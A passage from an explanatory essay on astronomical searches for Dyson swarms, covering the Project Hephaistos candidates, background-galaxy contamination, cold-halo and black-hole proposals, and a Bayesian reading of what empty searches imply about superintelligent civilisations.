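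A newer search covered fewer galaxies but could detect smaller swarms. According to the Russian news report *Астрономы не нашли «сфер Дайсона» в 129 галактиках* (2026), astronomers modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and could explain it without a Dyson swarm in any of them. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data. It could detect swarms capturing only 4% to 5% of the starlight in quiet galaxies with little dust, but swarms had to capture about 20% to be detected in galaxies forming many stars. The astronomers conclude with 95% confidence that at most 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing about a quarter of their light.

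These searches would miss a civilisation that had enclosed only its own star. The Milky Way shines as brightly as 65 billion Suns, so enclosing one star would make no measurable difference.

### Seven candidates among five million stars

To find a single swarm, astronomers have to check stars individually. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, started with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. They kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns without obvious contamination, and compared each one with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by Dyson spheres. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. A neural network then removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks, including inspection by eye, left seven candidates.

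Suazo and colleagues designed the search to detect swarms between 100 and 700 kelvin that captured at least about a tenth of their star's light. A tenth of the Sun's output is still 41 doublings above humanity's present energy use. They also stressed that brightness measurements alone can't prove that a Dyson sphere exists.

All seven candidates were M dwarfs, small red stars that are the most common kind. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars were ordinary and mature. This makes their extra infrared light harder to explain than if they were young, because young stars often have dusty discs. The two stars whose spectra the team took showed no sign of the hot gas that falls onto young stars.

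The most likely explanation is that the extra light comes from something else. WISE cannot separate objects closer than about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns, or 12 arcseconds at 22 microns. (An arcsecond is about the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away.) A distant galaxy obscured by dust can be almost invisible in ordinary light but bright in the infrared. If one lies behind a star, WISE records the two as a single object that is unusually bright in the infrared. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) proposed this explanation in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, after finding radio sources near three of the candidates.

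Later work has supported them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared the stars' exact positions with the centres of the infrared light and searched deeper images for hidden neighbours. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E, which show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star.

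| Candidate | Temperature of the supposed swarm | Share of starlight captured | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Radio source nearby; suggestive of a background galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Radio source; significant contamination |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Neighbour 3.6 arcseconds away; significant contamination |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
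| F | 176 K | 17% | Marginal signs of contamination |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Background galaxy with an active nucleus |

Only A and F still lack a firm explanation. That doesn't make them promising, since Ren and colleagues' position check had found nothing wrong with D, yet D's star turned out to supply only about 2% of the light at 15 microns. The rest came from an object that Webb could see separately from the star. A real swarm at D's supposed temperature would be far too close to its star for Webb to distinguish the two.

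Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a minority of their candidates. They estimated that each star had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy behind it. They applied this to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which implies two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been bright enough for WISE to detect only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars would give about 60 cases, but this is an overestimate because other steps in the search would have removed most of them.

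Astronomers don't yet know whether these galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates. For one particularly red type, the "hot dust-obscured galaxy", there would have to be about one per two square degrees of sky. Surveys have found about one per 30 square degrees, but they counted only brighter examples, and fainter ones are probably much more common.

### Colder places and black holes

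The Hephaistos search would have missed very cold swarms, which Garrett expects efficient computers to form. The Landauer limit is thirty times lower at 10 kelvin than at 300, so he imagines computers spread through the outskirts of a planetary system, at 5 to 28 kelvin. He calls this a Slysh halo, after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that Dyson spheres should run cold. Around the Sun, the halo would lie at about 100 to 3,000 times Earth's distance.

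Such a halo would have to be enormous, because cold surfaces radiate so little. At 12 kelvin, radiating one watt takes 425 square metres of thin film. But the halo would give off as much total heat as a smaller, hotter swarm, so it could be quite bright at wavelengths just under a millimetre. Garrett calculates that existing surveys could reveal a halo giving off 7 × 10¹⁹ watts at a distance of 33 light-years. That is about 3.5 million times humanity's energy use, or 22 doublings, about half the number needed to reach the Sun's full output.

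Garrett proposes this search, though he doesn't report a completed one. Cold dust around stars would be the main source of confusion, but careful measurements could distinguish it from solid panels because small grains give off relatively less light at the longest wavelengths. Garrett accepts Wright's case for small, hot computers when material is scarce, but expects material to be plentiful, since a halo bright enough to detect would need only about a fifth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Delays would be another drawback, as a signal would take about six days to cross a 12-kelvin halo around the Sun.

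Other proposals would search near black holes, where infalling matter can release far more energy than a star does. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) calculates that telescopes could detect the waste heat from a hot sphere around a black hole at wavelengths from ultraviolet to mid-infrared. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) suggests looking for infrared heat, unusual amounts of iron and silicates, and brief eclipses as parts of a swarm pass in front of the hot gas. *Microlensing Signatures of Dyson Sphere-like Structures around Primordial Black Holes* (2025) proposes using microlensing, in which a black hole's gravity briefly brightens a star behind it. Black holes' natural flickering and dust would complicate all of these searches.

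### How much an empty search counts

A search that finds nothing counts against the projection only if there was probably something to find. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that civilisations which develop superintelligence go on to build visible swarms. Suppose also that a search would detect a swarm within its range 90% of the time, and never mistakes anything else for one. If q is the chance that at least one sufficiently old civilisation of this kind is within range, then the chance of finding nothing is 1 − 0.9q if such civilisations build swarms, and 1 if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they build swarms falls from 50% to

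(1 − 0.9q) / (2 − 0.9q)

| Chance that a civilisation was within range (q) | Probability that they build swarms, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 16.0% |
| 99% | 9.8% |

Finding no swarms is strong evidence against the projection if a civilisation was almost certainly in the area searched, but it hardly matters if civilisations are rare. A less sensitive search provides weaker evidence. If it would miss half of all swarms, the figure in the middle row would be 43%.

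For nearby stars, q may be very small. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and Suazo and colleagues started with five million. Even if a thousand suitable civilisations were scattered at random through the galaxy, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including one, and finding nothing would lower the probability from 50% to 49%.

The galaxy searches cover far more civilisations, if there are any. If one in 10¹⁶ of the rocky planets in Lacki's search had produced a civilisation that shrouded its galaxy, there should have been about 30 for him to find. But these searches test a stronger prediction, since a civilisation would have to spread across a galaxy to be visible. Lacki's result is therefore compatible with a superintelligence stopping at one star, but harder to reconcile with the expectation that one with an open-ended goal would send probes from star to star.

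The light we now see from the edge of Lacki's region left 2.3 billion years ago, so a galaxy there could have been enclosed since then without our knowing.

If astronomers found life on several nearby planets, the table would change. Civilisations would seem more likely, so the same empty searches would be stronger evidence that they tend not to build Dyson spheres.

### The case for restraint

Some writers think advanced civilisations may be common but have good reasons not to build anything we would notice. In "The Transcension Hypothesis" (2012), the futurist John Smart argued that intelligence develops by packing more activity into less space. Brains are denser and more active than the simpler life that came before them, and computer chips are denser and more active still. If the trend continues, an advanced civilisation would move into ever smaller and denser machines, ending with something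 close to a black hole. In Smart's view, it would gain little from the rest of space, and interfering with younger civilisations would make them less varied and so less worth learning from.

Signal delays across a star-sized computer give some support to the idea that thinking machines should be compact. But a compact machine that used a star's worth of power would still have to radiate the heat. Smart's hypothesis therefore explains the lack of detections only if dense machines also need little energy, or if they can dump their heat into a black hole by some means nobody yet understands.

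Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in "The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" (2009) that rapid growth can't last. Human societies have sometimes outgrown their resources and collapsed, and a civilisation that tried to keep growing exponentially across the galaxy might do the same. The survivors would be those that grew slowly or stopped growing, and we could easily have overlooked them.

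Exponential growth must end. At 1% a year, a civilisation that used all the light of one star would need the light of 100 billion stars about 2,600 years later. It couldn't reach that many stars in time, because light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. But a civilisation would reach this limit only after it had captured all the light of its own star. Slow growth wouldn't prevent a swarm either. At 0.1% a year, the 44 doublings from our energy use to the Sun's output would take about 30,000 years, which is very little time in the history of a galaxy. Limits to growth would explain the absence of detected swarms only if civilisations stopped growing or collapsed long before they captured their star's light.

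Ćirković bases his case on efficiency. In "Against the Empire" (2008), he argued that people imagine galactic empires because of our history of conquest and our biological urge to multiply. A civilisation of machines might have neither, he argued, and could resemble a city-state, using its existing resources more efficiently instead of adding territory it could govern only through messages that took years to arrive. Garrett notes that Ćirković and Bradbury had earlier predicted that such civilisations would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, where computing is more efficient.

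This argument is persuasive for a civilisation that can meet its goals with a limited amount of computing, but not for one with an open-ended goal. Still, efficiency means a civilisation could be far more capable than ours long before we could see it.

### The single exception

The usual objection is that all these arguments work only if every society behaves the same way. Lacki, following the astrophysicist Michael Hart, finds it unbelievable that unrelated alien societies would all keep to a ban on expansion for billions of years. A single society that expanded could become visible across much of the universe, and rivalry might push others to expand too. Even at a few per cent of the speed of light, an expanding society could cross the Milky Way in a few million years.

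The strength of this objection depends on how many civilisations there are. Suppose each one independently has a 99% chance of never expanding. With ten civilisations, the chance that none expands is 90%. With 100 it is 37%, and with 1,000 about 1 in 23,000.

But their choices may not be independent. If physics makes compact computers better for nearly every purpose, it does so for every civilisation, so adding more wouldn't produce an exception. If there is even a 50% chance that such a universal reason exists, the chance of silence is at least 50%, however many civilisations there are. The objection is therefore strong if restraint depends on culture or ethics, but much weaker if it follows from physics. The reasons Smart and Ćirković give are partly physical. Haqq-Misra and Baum's argument also holds if fast growth reliably destroys the civilisations that attempt it, because the exceptions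 wouldn't last.

We might also fail to see a civilisation that was an exception to any rule of restraint. The Hephaistos search wouldn't have found one that had enclosed a single star on the far side of the Milky Way, and one that had begun to spread only recently might not have reached any region that astronomers have searched. An older civilisation with little interest in expanding might still prevent others from expanding.

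Lacki concludes that we are alone in the observable universe, or doomed, and very plausibly both. If no other civilisation has ever existed, we can't infer anything from the absence of Dyson spheres about what a superintelligence would do. If civilisations usually die out early, a superintelligence might well want a star's energy, but they would probably die out before building one, or the superintelligence might not survive long enough to finish a Dyson swarm.
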